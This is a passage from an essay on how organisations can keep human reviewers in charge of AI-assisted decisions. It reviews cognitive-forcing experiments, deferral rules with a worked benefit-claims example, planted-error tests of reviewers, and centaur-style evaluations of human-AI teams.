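Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means design features that interrupt quick acceptance and make a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds,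 or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | When the AI was wrong | Over all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forced participants did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. They followed the AI less often but did not get much better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time.

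The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly. People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them resist wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the choice of the right ingredient and the best replacement only among people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy effortful thinking). An employer who relies on forcing may therefore help the reviewers who already think hardest.

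Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the person to work out the rest. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but more than with full ones. A full explanation probably helps when it makes an answer easy to check, as in that study's tasks of finding the shortest path and correcting spelling. *AI Watchdog* cites five other experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

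In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing prompts on the kind of plan that an AI agent shows before it starts. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan, a question that seems likely to have exposed what the coding agent took "duplicate" to mean. People who got this prompt missed the fewest errors, but the difference from people who simply clicked "Proceed" wasn't statistically significant. In a regression that adjusted for individual differences, however, their odds of giving accurate feedback were about half those of people without a prompt. Participants preferred a different prompt, which asked what would happen if a step changed, but people who got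 that one missed the most errors. An office would need to test either prompt before adopting it.

### An AI that questions or criticises

In most forcing designs, the AI still recommends one answer and explains only that one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that this gives a person little help with the alternatives. It proposes that the person form hypotheses and the AI help test them.

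A loan officer might propose refusing an applicant because of three missed payments. The AI could then ask whether anything explains them, point out that the applicant had paid on time for the previous six years, and list the conditions under which a smaller loan would be safe. The officer frames the decision, and the AI makes her less likely to overlook something. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes similar roles for language models, such as asking guiding questions, but warns that design details can affect the accuracy of decisions.

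The evidence for this design is thin. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier work found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations without recommendations. That doesn't show how a whole department of loan officers would do. The officer still depends on the AI to choose the evidence, and a misleading selection may be harder to notice than a wrong recommendation. The conversation also takes time, and an AI that always objects will soon become as easy to ignore as a prescribing program that constantly gives warnings.

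### Dividing the work in advance

A fixed division assigns some parts of the work to the AI and others to a person, so nobody reviews everything. The program might calculate how likely an applicant is to repay, while the loan officer interviews her, records information the program doesn't have, and decides on the terms. This keeps people from changing right answers in the parts that the AI does better. The few experiments in the 2024 analysis that divided work in advance showed a small gain, which could have been due to chance.

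Dividing the work can also put the AI in charge. In *Human Tool* (2026), an AI agent can call on a person for particular contributions, much as it would call software. Teams that worked this way planned travel and wrote stories better, and reported less mental effort, than teams in which the person used the AI as a tool. The results may be very good for the person, but the AI largely organises the work and the person responds to its requests, as in a minotaur.

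An employer who divides work between people and an AI, and wants the people to stay in charge, has to give them the parts that determine the outcome. If a loan officer interviews the applicant but the bank decides by a cutoff that ignores her notes, she has no influence on the decision. Even a good division has to be revised regularly, because the AI may get better at some parts, and no one may be responsible for mistakes made where the human's part meets the AI's.

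### Deferral

A deferral rule sends a case to a person when the program is likely to do worse than she would. If *m*(*x*) is the chance that the program is right about case *x*, and *h*(*x*) is the chance that the person is, the simplest rule is to defer when:

*h*(*x*) > *m*(*x*)

An office rarely knows *h*(*x*) for each case, so it may have the program defer to a caseworker whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff. Suppose a program decides 10,000 benefit claims with 90% accuracy. Its confidence is above the cutoff for 8,000 claims, and it gets 97% of those right. It gets only 62% of the other 2,000 right, while a caseworker would get 80% of them right.

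| Claims | Number | Errors by the program alone | Errors with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is confident | 8,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Program is uncertain | 2,000 | 760 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 640 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93.6%, and the caseworker can spend five times as long on each claim she reviews as if she reviewed them all. She should decide without seeing the program's guess, or she may simply accept it.

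But the program now chooses which claims she sees. She never sees the 240 errors it makes with confidence, and if it has wrongly learned that seasonal workers are ineligible, she may never see a seasonal worker's claim. She will also lose her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The office can reduce both problems by also sending her a random sample of the confident cases. In a sample of 200, she should find about six errors if the program is still 97% right and about 20 if its accuracy has fallen to 90%, assuming she recognises them all. The sample won't catch most errors, but it can show that the rule has stopped working.

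Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a related design in which people make the decisions and the program advises them only when advice is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions this way than with constant advice. The program still controlled when people got advice, but it decided no cases alone, so the study didn't test deferral.

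### What the employer has to provide

None of these designs will work if the reviewer has 30 seconds per case. *MDEF-AI* cites research in which AI recommendations, even poor ones, influenced clinicians, and did so more under heavy mental load. It also cites a team that blamed most failures of clinical decision software on the organisation and how people used the software, rather than on the algorithm.

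Protected time also needs a caseload limit, so that the software never gives an officer more files than she can properly check in a day. When more applications arrive, the bank has to hire people, make applicants wait, or openly let the program decide some cases. All three are unpleasant, but customers and regulators can see them, whereas nobody outside the bank can see that a check was rushed. Evidence that hurried reviewers miss errors doesn't show how much a limit would help, because some reviewers would spend the extra time on something else.

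A bank can test whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by adding wrong recommendations to their queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. It corrects the rest before they affect anyone. The test needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 24 out of 40 could easily have a true catch rate anywhere between 45% and 75%. Planted errors also give reviewers more to find, which may make checking seem less pointless.

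The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or the bank will train people to spot fakes. The bank should also use the results to change workloads and training before it uses them to punish anyone, because reviewers who fear the test may start overriding good advice.

Practice without AI could use old cases whose outcomes the employer already knows. This gives reviewers feedback and puts no customer at risk. But it takes reviewers away from current work, and the studies of pilots and doctors don't show how much practice is enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in experiments with a medical setting that warnings about AI errors and biases reduced how much people absorbed a biased AI's mistakes. Warnings take little effort, so an employer could reasonably give them, but the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after a whole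 course on AI.

Reviewers also need authority to stop the system without penalty, so that a wrong override brings no more blame than a wrong acceptance. An employer can move towards this by asking for the same written reasons whether a reviewer agrees or disagrees with the system, and by letting her decision take effect before a manager reviews it. The employer has to accept in advance that some stops will be unnecessary.

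### How to measure whether people still matter

Most tests of AI leave people out. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, each evaluation has to specify who takes part, what interface they share, and how to score the result. It can also keep transcripts of how they worked. The score is:

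*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*K* is the AI's budget of computing or text, and *L* is the minutes of human time. Testers report how well the AI performs alone, *f*(*K*, 0), how well the person performs alone, *f*(0, *L*), and how well they perform together, *f*(*K*, *L*). They can also report how much each extra minute of human time adds.

Suppose a credit program gets 85% of decisions right alone. If an officer spends two minutes on each file, the team also gets 85% right, the same result as if the officer had signed off on every decision without reviewing it. With 20 minutes per file, the team gets 89% right. A bank that reported only the 89% would hide how much the result depends on the time it gives officers.

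Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that tests of AI working alone steer developers towards replacing people. The Stanford project was still preparing its evaluations when it published its page, so there is not yet evidence that the proposal changes what developers build.

A framework published in *National Science Review* in 2026 uses a broader measure called "team utility", which combines performance, human engagement and mental alignment (roughly, how far the person and the AI understand the task in the same way). This would at least distinguish an engaged officer from one who routinely clicks "accept".

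But a high score on any of these measures doesn't show that the person has primacy. Performance can be high because she copies a good program, and alignment can be high because she has learned to see applicants in the program's categories. Some of the most engaged consultants in the GPT-4 study argued with the chatbot at length and still ended up believing its mistake. To find out who is deciding, an organisation has to check each part of the decision separately.

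| Part of the decision | A possible check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Have the responsible people change the goal, then see whether outcomes change | Outcomes stay the same |
| Framing and options | Ask some reviewers to list options before they see the AI's | They almost never choose an option that the AI didn't offer |
| Choosing | Alter the AI's advice on a random sample of test files | Decisions follow the advice whatever the file contains |
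| Stopping or reversing | Hold unannounced drills and follow each override to its result | The stop comes too late, or somebody reverses it |
| Answering | Ask the named person to explain a random selection of past decisions | She can only repeat the AI's output |

The third check is the easiest to put into numbers. For example, an officer gets 200 old files, and a program randomly marks half of them "approve" and half "refuse". If she approves 80% of the first half and 30% of the second, the advice has moved her decisions by 50 percentage points. The figure would be zero if she ignored the advice and 100 if she always followed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment with invented mammogram suggestions.

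A large influence isn't necessarily bad, because people should listen to a good adviser. The bank could also run the opposite test by adding a document that only the officer sees, such as a contract for a new job, to half the files. If the contract hardly changes her decisions but the program's mark changes half of them, she is contributing very little herself.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a lighter method, recording each person's answer and confidence before and after the AI's advice. An employer that already asks people for their own judgment before showing them the advice would get these records without extra work. The records show how often the AI changed a person's mind, but they can't show how much years of working with it had already influenced the person's first answer.

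### Matching the design to the decision

In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) suggest using a task's risk and complexity to decide whether an AI should work alone, assist people, or challenge them. The choice should also depend on whether people can undo the decision and how fast they have to make it.

When mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as in sorting incoming mail, people can let the AI decide and check a sample. Approving every item would take attention they need elsewhere. Deferral suits large numbers of factual decisions with moderate stakes, such as whether a claimant's income is below a limit, provided that people also see some of the cases the AI is confident about and claimants can get a hearing.

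A cancer diagnosis has high stakes and is hard to undo, but a doctor usually has time to think. She can make her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's independent answer, then ask a colleague to review any disagreements. Avoiding the wrong operation is worth the extra half hour.

That procedure is useless when a decision takes less than a second. People have to make the important choices beforehand, by deciding where the system may act, what it may never do, and what will shut it down automatically. If its actions are irreversible and nobody can write limits they would accept responsibility for, people shouldn't switch it on.

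Disputes over values need different treatment because no accuracy test can show which answer is right. Examples are how much hardship justifies an exception and how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumour. An AI can supply facts and raise objections, but it should probably not recommend an answer, because its recommendation would anchor people here too, and planted errors couldn't reveal the effect. Those with the authority to set the goal should decide, after hearing from the people affected.

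Many decisions contain both kinds of dispute. Whether the packer's scanner was faulty is a factual question, which software could answer by comparing its records with those of other scanners from the same shift. But her manager should decide, after talking to her, whether a month of slow work is a good enough reason to dismiss someone.
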